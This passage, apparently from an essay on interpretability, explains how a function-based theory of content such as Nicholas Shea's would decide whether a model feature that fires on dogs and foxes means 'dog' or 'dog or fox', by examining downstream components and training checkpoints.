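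Under a theory that bases content on function, the tester would look at what happens after the feature fires. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that on such theories a state's content depends on the later parts of the system that use it and on how it contributes to the system's successes and failures. In Nicholas Shea's version, learning can stabilise that use, so the system needs no evolutionary history. For the dog feature, the tester would identify the components that take it as input and ask the model questions about the animals in new passages, such as whether the animal is likely to have an owner. Suppose that when the feature fires, these components push the answer towards "yes", which is usually right for dogs and wrong for foxes. The tester would then check saved versions of the model to see whether training had strengthened the connections between the feature and these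 components because they improved the model's predictions about dogs. If so, the feature's firings on foxes would be errors, whether or not the fox link depended on the dog link. But if the later components used the feature only to predict words like "fur" and "tail", it would do its job equally well on foxes, and *dog or fox* would be the better label.
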